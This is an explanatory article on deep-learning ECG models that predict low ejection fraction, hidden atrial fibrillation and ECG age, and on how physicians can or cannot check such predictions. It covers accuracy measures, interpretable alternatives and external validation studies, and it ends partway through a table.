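# Electrocardiogram AI predictions that physicians cannot check on the tracing

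## Background: the electrocardiogram, older software and deep-learning predictions

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It costs little and takes about ten seconds, and physicians have relied on it since Willem Einthoven introduced his string galvanometer, a sensitive current meter, more than a century ago. For decades, ECG machines have come with software that prints a preliminary interpretation. This older software names features a physician can find on the recording, such as a long interval or an early beat. Since 2019, researchers have reported neural networks that use an ordinary ECG to predict a weak heart muscle, a rhythm disorder absent during the recording, or the patient's age. Physicians cannot confirm or reject these predictions by looking at the recording.

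### What an ECG records

A resting heart muscle cell keeps a voltage across its membrane. When a beat begins, that voltage collapses and reverses (depolarisation). The change spreads from cell to cell, the muscle contracts, and the cells then restore their resting voltage (repolarisation). *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a joint standard from three American heart societies, describes the ECG as a record of the voltage differences that these changes produce between fixed sites on the body surface. A "lead" is the curve from one pair of sites, or from one site measured against several others combined. The standard ECG has twelve leads, which show the same beats from different directions and together make up the tracing. Much of the heart's electrical activity never reaches the skin, because electrical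 forces that point in opposite directions at the same moment cancel out.

A normal beat starts in the sinus node, a patch of tissue in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. As the electrical change (depolarisation) spreads across both atria, it produces a small bump, the P wave. It then reaches the ventricles, the two lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the body. Their depolarisation produces the tall, narrow QRS complex, which normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds in adults. The broader T wave follows as the ventricles recover. Physicians also read the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave. When beats start in the sinus node, the heart is in sinus rhythm. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire chaotically, the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular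 times.

These waves record the heart's electrical activity, not its movement. The usual measure of pumping is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that one beat drives out. A ventricle that holds 120 ml and ejects 72 ml has an ejection fraction of 60%. Physicians normally measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination that shows the walls of the heart contracting. Electrical activity triggers pumping, and disease can disturb both. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) suggests that early changes inside the heart's cells, for instance in how they handle calcium, might alter the ECG before the ejection fraction falls. This mechanism is a conjecture, and no one has turned it into a sign that a physician could look for.

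### Rule-based software

Programs that help interpret ECGs date back to the 1950s and are now a standard part of ECG equipment (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025, *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*). Most of these programs follow the same steps.

The program first filters the signal to remove noise. Breathing makes the baseline drift, while muscle tremor and mains electricity add a fast jitter. *Evaluating the impacts of digital ECG denoising on the interpretive capabilities* lists atrial fibrillation among the conditions that such artefacts can imitate. But heavy filtering can distort the tracing. According to Kligfield and colleagues, a filter that keeps only frequencies between 1 and 30 hertz gives a steady, clean-looking curve that is unfit for diagnosis. Cutting off the high frequencies rounds off notches and lowers the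 peaks of the QRS complex, so Kligfield, Mason and Gettes (2007), in *Summary on the Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*, ask for an upper limit of at least 150 hertz in adults. A badly chosen low cutoff can shift the ST segment, where physicians look for signs of a heart attack.

Next the program finds the beats, separates stray ones from the dominant kind, and averages the dominant beats into one representative beat for each lead. It marks where each wave begins and ends and uses those marks to measure durations and voltages. A program that takes the earliest start and the latest end of a wave across all leads will report longer durations than a physician who measures in a single lead. Kligfield and colleagues note that different systems can disagree on the same ECG by enough to change the diagnosis. *The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram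 (ECG) Cohort* dealt with this problem by reprocessing every recording with one version of one program, Marquette 12SL.

The software then applies diagnostic criteria to the measurements. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) gives the example of first-degree heart block, a delay in the passage of the signal from the atria to the ventricles, which the computer diagnoses if the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds. People write such rules, generally from the range of values found in a reference population. Some programs use statistical methods instead of fixed rules, but they also work from measurements that people chose. Finally, the machine prints a statement. Manufacturers and local laboratories used to word these statements as they liked, often with redundant or misleading terms, so the American societies created a common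 list of 117 primary statements in 14 categories.

A physician then has to confirm or correct the statement, a step the 2007 standard described as still necessary. Schläpfer and Wellens (2017), in *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms*, called a second reading by an experienced reader essential, partly because inexperienced physicians may accept a wrong statement without noticing. The reader can also catch faults in the recording itself. If a technician places two of the chest electrodes too high, for example, the tracing can wrongly suggest damage to the front wall of the heart. At the Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group behind much of the newer work, the machine reads first, and a trained technician supervised by a physician then corrects the diagnostic labels where needed (Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019, *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification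 of patients*). The corrected readings go into an archive that later supplied the training data for neural networks.

Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, still consider rule-based software an important part of routine practice and see deep learning as an addition to it.

### How a deep-learning ECG model learns

A rule-based program can report only findings that someone has written criteria for. Earlier statistical models were similarly limited to the measurements people chose. A person might pick QRS duration as a promising sign of a weak ventricle, and the model would then estimate how much weight to give it. A deep-learning ECG model takes in the whole recording as a grid of numbers. At 500 samples per second, ten seconds of twelve leads come to 60,000 values. Attia and colleagues used 40,000 of them, because four of the twelve leads are simple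 combinations of two others and add no information.

Training needs a large set of ECGs, each paired with a label, the answer the model should give. The network is a long chain of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. For each ECG, the network produces an output, often a probability. An error function measures how far that output is from the label, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions over hundreds of thousands of recordings, the outputs come close to the labels. Most ECG models are convolutional networks, in which small filters slide along the recording. Some filters combine neighbouring moments within one lead, and others combine several leads at one moment. Training determines what the filters respond to, along with the rest of the network's weights.

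Developers hold back some patients' data for testing, because a network can fit its training data too closely. Attia and colleagues put 70% of their patients in the training set, used 10% to tune the model, and kept 20% for the final test. Sau and Ng recommend also testing on patients from a different population.

The kind of prediction a network makes depends on where its training labels come from. Some labels come from reading the tracing itself. Siontis and colleagues describe a network that learned 21 heart rhythms from labels agreed on by a committee of cardiologists, and it matched the committee exactly on 80% of 828 test ECGs. Such a model may be quicker or more accurate than a single cardiologist, but it identifies findings that cardiologists can see. Other labels come from outside the tracing, such as from an echocardiogram, an ECG recorded on a different day, or a birth date. Developers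 can then train a network without knowing which part of the tracing relates to the label, or whether any part does. If a pattern links the two across enough patients, training can find it, and the network can then make predictions for which textbooks give no criteria.

Networks can be trained to predict many kinds of labels from an ECG. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* describes networks trained on 124,415 ECGs, one per person, to predict age, sex, body mass index and ABO blood type. The prediction of sex was correct in about 87% of cases. Physicians do not identify sex from an ECG that reliably in ordinary work, and the network does not provide a rule they could use to do so.

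Some conditions leave no mark on the ECG, and Siontis and colleagues point out that no network can recover information missing from the recording. A model also learns the errors in its labels. AJMC's *AI Can Help ECG Detect Atrial Fibrillation, Mayo Clinic Study Says* reports that the researchers thought some patients they had labelled as free of atrial fibrillation probably had it. The pattern a model learns may also have little to do with the disease. Sau and Ng cite a review of models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays, many of which relied on irrelevant parts of the image, such as the marker of a portable X-ray machine, which is used more often for sicker patients. An ECG model could in principle make the same kind of mistake, and a physician could not detect it from the tracing.

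### Three predictions

A low ejection fraction means that the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The cutoff varies between studies, from 35% to 50%. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, January 2019) first reported that a neural network could detect a low ejection fraction from the ECG alone. The network was trained on paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients.

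Hidden atrial fibrillation comes and goes and is absent during the ECG recording. In Healio's *AI may identify AF in patients during normal sinus rhythm* (2019), the Mayo cardiologist Paul Friedman compared detecting it to looking at today's ocean and telling that yesterday's waves were big. In August 2019, Attia and colleagues reported the first network to detect it. The label for each ECG depended on whether another ECG from the same patient, taken earlier or at most 31 days later, showed atrial fibrillation or the related rhythm atrial flutter.

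ECG age is the age a network estimates from a tracing after training on ECGs paired with patients' calendar ages. Many researchers interpret a gap between ECG age and calendar age as a sign of biological ageing. In 2019, Mayo Clinic researchers reported a deep network for estimating ECG age, trained on 499,727 people and tested on 275,056, according to *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction* (2025).

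All three predictions came from the Mayo Clinic, which has a financial interest in at least one of them. Attia, Kapa and colleagues disclose that the clinic licensed the ejection-fraction technology to Eko, a maker of digital stethoscopes with built-in ECG electrodes, and that four of the researchers may benefit from the agreement.

### How studies measure accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. A physician with a printed result knows the model's output but not whether the patient has the condition, so the useful figures are the positive predictive value, the share of positive outputs that are correct, and the negative predictive value, the share of negative outputs that are correct.

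The difference matters a great deal when a condition is rare. For example, a hypothetical model with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, close to those of the first ejection-fraction network, might be applied to 10,000 people.

| | 8% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 800 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 680 | 170 |
| Missed | 120 | 30 |
| Healthy but flagged | 1,380 | 1,470 |
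| Healthy and unflagged | 7,820 | 8,330 |
| Positive predictive value | 33% | 10% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.5% | 99.6% |

The model is the same in both columns, but nine out of ten alarms in the second are false. The negative predictive value looks very high there, but 98% of that group didn't have the condition to begin with. Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, can mislead in a similar way, because a program that answered "no" for everyone in the second group would score 98%.

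Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cutoff above which the network's score counts as positive. A lower cutoff catches more patients but raises more false alarms. Attia and colleagues chose the cutoff that made sensitivity and specificity about equal in their tuning data, then applied it unchanged to the test patients.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance over all possible cutoffs, so no single cutoff has to be chosen. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Because the AUC doesn't account for how common the condition is, a model can have a high AUC and a low positive predictive value. Shaulian and colleagues warn about this for the rarer heart diseases.

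ECG age needs a different measure of accuracy because its output is a number of years. Researchers usually report the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between estimated and calendar age, which was 6.9 years for the Mayo network that *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability* (2026) describes. This measure counts every difference as an error, although researchers also interpret the difference as a sign that a heart is older or younger than its owner.

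## What can be checked on the tracing

Checking an output means comparing it with something other than the software that produced it. A physician can look at the ECG, order another examination, or find out how often the software has been right before. These checks differ in how much time and money they take and in whether they can reveal an error for the patient being examined.

### Three checks

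Checking an output on the tracing means confirming or rejecting it by looking at the ECG it came from. The physician uses the same recording as the software but a different method, and usually has an answer in seconds. This works only when the output is about something visible on the tracing.

A reference test is a separate examination whose result physicians accept as the truth, such as an echocardiogram for the ejection fraction. Physicians can use a reference test to check any kind of software, because they don't need to know how the software arrived at its output. But reference tests take time and money, and some predictions don't have one.

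A track record is the accuracy researchers have measured over many past cases, or the effect on those patients' health. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, trained a deep network on Stanford patients to detect an ejection fraction below 35%. At the cutoff where sensitivity and specificity were both 86%, 40% of the Stanford patients it flagged had the condition. A physician who receives a positive output cannot tell from that figure whether the output is correct for this patient.

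Researchers need reference tests to build a track record, because they have to know the truth in each past case, but the two are different checks. In *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, Chen, Huang and Hou (2026) consider separately how reliable each ECG application's reference test is and whether anyone has tested the model in other populations and hospitals and on other devices. Accuracy at one hospital may not hold at the next, so in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, researchers tested a small version of EchoNext, a network that flags structural heart disease, on another hospital's records.

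### Two partial checks

A physician can check whether the recording is sound and whether the AI's output fits the patient, even when the output does not correspond to anything visible on the tracing. These checks can reveal reasons to distrust the output, but they cannot confirm it.

Physicians can often see faults in the recording. Muscle tremor blurs the baseline. Swapped arm electrodes invert lead I, so its P wave and QRS complex usually point downwards. If the name on the printout is wrong, or the tracing looks nothing like the patient's previous one, the ECG may belong to someone else. Software can produce a number that looks reliable from any of these recordings unless a quality filter stops it. Hughes and colleagues excluded 5,260 of 46,254 ECGs because they failed an automated quality check, so their accuracy figures apply only to recordings that pass one.

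A pacemaker also calls for caution, because when it triggers the beat from inside a ventricle, the QRS complex is usually wide whether or not the muscle is weak. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that rECHOmmend, an earlier network for structural heart disease, was less accurate in patients with pacemakers. *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* (Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for low ejection fraction that flagged 429 test ECGs, 237 of which showed a paced rhythm. Many of those patients may well have had weak hearts, but a physician who sees the pacemaker's spikes knows that the device shaped the QRS complex.

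A recording can also look technically sound to a physician and still mislead a network. The Stanford network had an AUC of 0.94 on Stanford patients but only 0.72 or 0.74 (the paper gives both figures) on volunteers from the UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Hughes and colleagues suspected a difference in how the ECG machines process the signal but could not find one when they inspected the recordings. Chen and colleagues list recording devices and filtering among the shortcuts that ECG models may use instead of signs of disease.

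Physicians can check an output against the patient's symptoms, physical examination and earlier tests. A low-ejection-fraction alert is more believable in a breathless patient with swollen legs than in one whose echocardiogram was normal last week. But the alerts that fit the patient worst could also add the most information. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department with worsening breathlessness and a cough after exposure to wildfire smoke. His chest X-ray was normal, and physicians treated him for asthma. EchoNext, which was running there as part of a trial, flagged his ECG. An echocardiogram then revealed advanced heart muscle disease, and he received a heart transplant six months later.

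A physician who rejected the alert because it didn't fit would have made a serious mistake. But the hospital chose this case to present its own product, and one success cannot show how often alerts that don't fit are correct.

### The claim matters more than the software

The label "atrial fibrillation" printed above an ECG describes the tracing itself, so a reader can check it by looking for irregularly timed QRS complexes and missing P waves. If regular P waves precede the beats, the label is wrong, and the reader can cross it out without ordering a test.

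Physicians can misread findings that are visible on the tracing. *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* reports that healthcare professionals correctly identified atrial fibrillation in 65 of 76 readings, but left bundle branch block, an interruption in the electrical pathway to the left ventricle, in only 39 of 76. In a rhythm study tabulated in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, human experts had a sensitivity of about 71% for atrial fibrillation and flutter. A colleague with the same tracing could find and correct these mistakes.

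Rule-based software also prints "left ventricular hypertrophy by voltage," but a reader can check only part of that statement on the tracing. Hypertrophy means that the muscle wall has thickened, and thicker muscle tends to produce larger voltages. One common rule adds the depth of the S wave (the downward part of the QRS complex) in chest lead V1 to the height of the R wave (its upward peak) in V5 or V6, and is met when the sum reaches 3.5 millivolts. A reader can check the sum with a ruler but cannot confirm that the muscle is thick. Slim young people often exceed the limit with normal hearts, because little tissue lies between the heart and the electrodes.

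Detecting a thickened left ventricular wall from an ECG remains difficult with deep learning. According to AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025), EchoNext had an AUC of 0.77 for this condition, the lowest among those it detects, compared with 0.90 for a low ejection fraction.

Deep-learning software can also produce labels that a physician can check on the tracing, as the network for 21 heart rhythms does. PMcardio, the app in the British comparison, uses AI to label findings such as atrial fibrillation and complete heart block, which are also visible on the tracing.

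| Printed output | Software | What the reader can confirm on the tracing | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Rule-based | Irregular beats, no P waves | Nothing |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy by voltage | Rule-based | Large QRS voltages | Whether the muscle is thick |
| Name of the present rhythm | Deep learning | The rhythm | Nothing |
| Low ejection fraction | Deep learning | No agreed sign | How well the ventricle pumps |

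Physicians can therefore use the tracing to check claims about the tracing itself, but not claims about something it does not show. Rule-based programs and neural networks both make both kinds of claims. Deep learning has changed how many claims of the second kind physicians receive and whether those claims come with a visible feature. The hypertrophy statement at least mentions the voltage it is based on.

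Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* that physicians widely accept AI models for atrial fibrillation and slow sinus rhythm, which a reader can confirm by eye. They say use for low ejection fraction remains limited, partly because physicians struggle to connect the prediction with anything they recognise.

### How much cardiologists can see

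Cardiologists may see something on the tracing even when there is no agreed sign of a condition. The developers of EchoNext tested this in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. EchoNext takes in the ECG curves and seven standard values, such as age, sex and QRS duration. It estimates whether the patient has any of several conditions that normally require an echocardiogram to diagnose, including an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a thickened heart wall, valve disease and high pressure in the lung arteries.

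Thirteen cardiologists judged from ECGs whether the patient had structural heart disease. Published accounts differ on how many ECGs they read. *AI can detect heart conditions from electrocardiograms with greater accuracy than cardiologists*, by Pérez and Bordallo, gives 150, read with and without the model's help. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) gives 3,200. NewYork-Presbyterian, the developers' hospital, reports 3,200 reviews, half of them with AI assistance, so 3,200 is the number of readings and 150 the number of tracings. If all thirteen had read every ECG both ways, they would have made 3,900 readings, so some probably read only part of the set.

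| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 64% | | |
| Cardiologists shown the model's result | 69% | 65% | 72% |
| Model alone | 77% | 73% | 81% |

AJMC's breakdown shows that the model was 77% accurate overall and found about 73% of the patients with disease. NewYork-Presbyterian mistakenly describes the 77% as the share of heart problems that the model found.

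The cardiologists' sensitivity, specificity and 64% accuracy are consistent only if roughly 42% of the readings concerned patients with structural heart disease. Answering "no disease" every time would then have been right about 58% of the time, so cardiologists reading alone did only about six percentage points better.

Cardiologists who saw the model's result scored 69%, but they would have scored 77% by copying its answer every time. So when they disagreed with the model, it was right more often than they were. They may have had no way to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, or they may have distrusted it in general. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

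Pérez and Bordallo point out that the cardiologists had neither the patient's history nor a physical examination. The study therefore tested what they could read from the tracing alone, and it probably underrates how well cardiologists do in a clinic, where they can also judge whether an answer fits the patient. The researchers also have a stake in the result, since Columbia University has applied for a patent on the algorithm and Pierre Elias, who led the work, founded a company to develop it. Elias told Physics World that he has read more than 10,000 ECGs and cannot see in them what the model detects.

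### Three meanings of "cannot be seen"

A statement like Elias's can mean three things. The differences may be too small to see. On standard ECG paper, a voltage difference of 0.02 millivolts is a fifth of a millimetre high. The pattern may also be visible, but physicians have never been taught what it means. Or a reader may be able to measure the parts of the pattern but not combine them by eye, because the rule for combining them is too long.

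Teaching can help physicians recognize a pattern they have never learned. If a rule is complicated, software can help by showing its inputs for the reader to confirm. If a pattern is imperceptible, physicians can rely only on a reference test or a track record.

Katsushika and colleagues found evidence that part of the signal for low ejection fraction is perceptible but untaught. They trained a model on 178 standard measurements taken from ECGs at the University of Tokyo Hospital, with 40% as the cutoff for a low ejection fraction. A mathematical method then split each prediction into the contributions of the individual measurements. Apart from the paced ECGs, the model's alarms came down to combinations of six findings:

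- inverted T waves in leads that face the left side of the heart
- low QRS voltages in several leads
- Q waves, the initial downward part of the QRS complex, in chest leads V3 to V6
- a slow rise to the peak of the QRS complex in left-sided leads
- long S waves in V2 and V3
- a long QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, after correction for heart rate

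A cardiologist can find each of these. Seven cardiologists with more than eight years of experience read 100 ECGs, half from patients with a low ejection fraction. They judged by impression which patients had one, because no established criteria exist. They then watched a video about the six findings and read the same ECGs again in a different order.

| | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
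| Accuracy | 62.9% | 73.9% |
| Sensitivity | 37.4% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 88.3% | 76.6% |

The readers found almost twice as many of the weak hearts, but their false alarms also nearly doubled, from about 12% to 23% of the patients with normal pumping. Part of the change came from a greater readiness to say yes. But the readers also got better at telling the two groups apart, since the gap between their rates of correct and false alarms grew from 26 to 48 percentage points.

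Practice may explain some of the gain, because no comparison group read the ECGs twice without the video. Also, half the patients in the experiment had the condition, compared with about one in ten in the hospital's own test data. At the hospital's rate, readers with the same accuracy would find 71 weak hearts among 1,000 patients after the video, up from 37 before it, and raise about 211 false alarms, up from 105. About a quarter of the alarms would be correct both before and after the video.

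### Models built on named measurements

Hughes and colleagues asked how much of a deep network's accuracy could come from measurements that ordinary ECG software already makes. They used the same 40,994 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from Stanford to train both a deep network on the raw curves and several simpler models on up to 555 measurements, ranging from the heart rate to the area under the QRS complex in a single lead.

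The most accurate of the simpler models was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a wave lasts longer than a given time. The forest reached an AUC of 0.92, against 0.94 for the deep network, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It had 50 trees with up to seven questions in a row, or up to 6,350 cutoffs in all. A physician could in principle check any one cutoff, but could not work through the whole forest by eye.

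The researchers also cut the list to five measurements that a physician can make by hand. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The table applies the published weights to two invented patients. Lead aVR records the heart from the right shoulder, and its T wave normally points down.

| Measurement | Weight | Patient A | Adds | Patient B | Adds |
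|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-wave height in aVR (microvolts) | 0.00369 | −250 | −0.92 | +100 | +0.37 |
| QRS duration in V3 (milliseconds) | 0.0203 | 90 | +1.83 | 130 | +2.64 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 0.0197 | 65 | +1.28 | 95 | +1.87 |
| Deepest point of the QRS complex in V3 (microvolts) | −0.000476 | −800 | +0.38 | −2,000 | +0.95 |
| Corrected QT interval (milliseconds) | 0.00673 | 410 | +2.76 | 480 | +3.23 |
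| Constant | | | −9.10 | | −9.10 |
| Sum (logarithm of the odds) | | | −3.77 | | −0.04 |
| Probability of an ejection fraction below 35% | | | 2% | | 49% |

This small model had an AUC of 0.86. Among patients who had also had an NT-proBNP blood test for heart failure, its AUC was 0.79, slightly higher than the blood test's 0.77. The T wave in lead aVR alone had an AUC of 0.77 across the whole test group. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that physicians often ignore lead aVR, so its T wave may be another sign that physicians could see but are not taught to look for.

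Checking the recording for errors is more useful because a physician can verify every number in the table. Suppose a technician swaps patient A's arm electrodes. Lead aVR then shows what lead aVL normally shows, and its T wave might measure +50 instead of −250 microvolts, raising the model's estimate from 2% to between 6% and 7%. A physician who sees that lead I is upside down can trace the error to the swap and discard the result. With a deep network, the physician could see the swap but not how much it had changed the output.

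Verifying the inputs and the arithmetic does not show that the conclusion is right. Similarly, when hypertrophy is diagnosed by voltage, the measurements can be correct while the state of the muscle remains unknown. The small model's output also can't be used to verify the deep network's. It is a second estimate from the same recording, and usually the less accurate one, so when the two disagree, the physician knows that at least one is wrong but not which.

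The small model did hold up better in new settings. On the UK Biobank volunteers its AUC was 0.83, well above the deep network's, though only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low ejection fraction. But at Columbia's hospital the deep network again did better, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.80. Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, applied the same approach to data from 21,471 Japanese patients, aiming to put simplified models into a web application for physicians.

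Zhou and colleagues object that many of the 555 measurements are unavailable on other manufacturers' machines and that values differ markedly between devices. They still use named features, but a network estimates them from the raw curves, as the probability of each of 71 conventional ECG diagnoses, such as "normal ECG" or "incomplete left bundle branch block". A tree-based model uses those 71 probabilities to predict an ejection fraction of 45% or less. Trained on 72,475 ECGs from the public EchoNext dataset, it reached an AUC of 0.88 on that dataset's test patients and 0.87 on patients from another hospital. The small public EchoNext network reached 0.85 and 0.81 on the same groups. They did not compare their model with the full EchoNext network.

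The predictors' names make this model look easier to check than it is. In the diagnostic model, an ECG counted as showing incomplete left bundle branch block when the estimated probability reached 0.163. The best cutoff for using that probability to detect a low ejection fraction was 0.00035, more than 400 times lower. For "normal ECG", the corresponding values were 0.37 and 0.0036. At such low probabilities no cardiologist would report a block, and the number probably reflects a faint resemblance to one. Zhou and colleagues show one patient in whom the predictor for strain or enlargement of the left atrium passed its ordinary diagnostic cutoff, and a reader might recognise something on that tracing. But over most of the range in which the model separates weak hearts from normal ones, a reader would not give the pattern the predictor's name.

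Developers also use saliency maps, which colour the parts of a tracing that most influenced a network's output. As Katsushika and colleagues note of such explanations in general, they show what influenced the result but not the reasoning that led from finding to result, and a wrong prediction produces a map just as a correct one does.

It is uncertain how much of the signal for low ejection fraction is imperceptible. The two-point gap between the random forest and the deep network at Stanford suggests that ordinary software measurements capture most of it. But physicians would not judge some of those 555 measurements by eye, such as the largest angle of the T wave in a horizontal plane through the chest, so software can detect a low ejection fraction from features that a physician cannot see. The Stanford result also covers only this condition. For hidden atrial fibrillation, Hughes and colleagues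 report that an earlier model built on simple measurements fell far short of deep networks, which leaves much more room for patterns that no one has yet named.

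## Low ejection fraction: checking a prediction by echocardiogram

A low ejection fraction is the easiest of the three predictions to check because it has a reference test, the echocardiogram, which usually takes less than an hour. How well the echocardiogram checks the prediction depends on how soon it follows the ECG, which patients get one, and how reliable the reading is.

### Accuracy from 2019 to 2026

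For the 2019 Mayo Clinic network, a low ejection fraction meant 35% or less. Attia, Kapa and colleagues tested the network on 52,870 patients, and it reached an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. These were also Mayo patients, so the result did not show how well the network would perform elsewhere.

Anumana later turned the network into a commercial device. The new version used a cutoff of 40%, in line with American heart failure guidelines, and rejected poor recordings. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested it on the records of 16,000 patients from Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah. Each patient had had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other, and half had had them within about a day. The device had an AUC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%.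 The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received these results and cleared the device. Anumana paid for the study, and the Mayo Clinic and several of the researchers may profit from sales.

The accuracy figures cover only 13,960 of the 16,000 patients, because the other 2,040 recordings failed the device's quality checks. A filter setting on the ECG machine caused 1,719 of these failures. If every missing answer is counted as wrong, sensitivity drops to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. This is the harshest way to count, since a physician who gets an error message knows there is no answer to rely on. The study also left out pacemaker rhythms, which the developers had excluded from training.

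Pandey, Keshvani and colleagues (2026), in *Does an AI-ECG algorithm accurately detect left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, tested a different network, AiTiALVSD, at eight outpatient facilities in Kenya. Of the 1,444 patients who also had an echocardiogram within seven days, 204 (14.1%) had an ejection fraction below 40%. The network had a sensitivity of 95.6%, a specificity of 79.4% and a negative predictive value of 99.1%. It flagged about 31% of the 1,444 patients, including about 256 false alarms, and missed 9 of the 204 with a low ejection fraction. UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026) reports that the network identified the condition in 14.1% of these patients, but that is the share the echocardiograms identified. AstraZeneca funded the study, and Medical AI supplied the network.

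Two further studies show how much the setting matters. König, Hohenstein and colleagues applied a freely available network from another research group to patients of a heart centre in Leipzig (*Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, 2023). Attia, Tseng and colleagues applied the Mayo network to a general population sample aged 35 to 69 in two Russian cities (*External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, 2021).

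| Setting | Low means | Share with low ejection fraction | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, 2019 | ≤35% | 7.8% | 86.3% | 85.7% | 34% (calculated) |
| Four US health systems | ≤40% | 7.9% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 30.5% |
| Leipzig heart centre | <40% | 14.9% | 82% | 77% | 40% |
| Kenyan outpatients | <40% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 79.4% | 43.2% |
| Russian general population | ≤35% | 0.6% | 26.9% | 97.4% | 5.9% |

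The sensitivity estimate from the Russian study is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 12% to 48%) because only 26 of the 4,277 participants had the condition. The network found 7 of them. The participants were younger and healthier than Mayo patients, and their ECGs came from a different make of machine with different filters. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences on sensitivity.

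*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pools five external validations with 101,875 patients, including the American and Leipzig studies, and finds a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. These patients were already in medical care, and the share with low ejection fraction ranged from 6.0% to 15.6% across the test sets, far higher than in the Russian sample.

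### What one alarm is worth

With the 2019 figures and 20 affected patients among 1,000, the network correctly flags about 17 patients and wrongly flags about 140, so 11% of the flagged patients have a low ejection fraction. If 141 of the 1,000 have the condition, as in the Kenyan group, it correctly flags about 122 and wrongly flags about 123, so about half of the flagged patients have it. The network also misses 19 affected patients, compared with 3 in the first group.

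A physician can use odds to do the same calculation for a single patient. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of unaffected people whom the network flags, here 0.863 / 0.143, or about 6. An alarm multiplies the odds of the condition by that ratio. If 2% of similar patients have a weak heart, the odds are 20 to 980, and an alarm raises them to about 120 to 980, which gives the same 11%. If the physician puts the chance at 40% based on the patient's symptoms, an alarm raises it to 80%.

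The likelihood ratio varies between kinds of patient, although the calculation assumes it is constant. Carter and colleagues found lower sensitivity in people under 40 and lower specificity in the oldest patients. In people who had already had heart failure or a heart attack, the device detected most low ejection fractions but raised many more false alarms. Physicians would often order an echocardiogram for these patients anyway.

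The network calculates a continuous score, but American rules for this type of device currently allow it to report only a positive or negative result. The physician therefore sees the same positive result for a patient just above the threshold as for one far above it.

### The cutoff changes the score

Changing the ejection fraction that counts as "low" can change the measured accuracy even when the device's outputs stay the same. Carter and colleagues report that the device flagged 92.3% of patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less and 13.7% of those with 50% or more. Based on their counts, it also flagged about half of the 924 patients between 40% and 50%. These flags were all false alarms under the study's definition. The table reclassifies the same 3,036 alarms under other definitions.

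| Low means | Patients with low ejection fraction | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≤30% | 545 | 92% | 81% | 17% |
| ≤40% (as in the study) | 1,096 | 84.5% | 83.6% | 30.5% |
| <50% | 2,020 | 69% | 86% | 46% |

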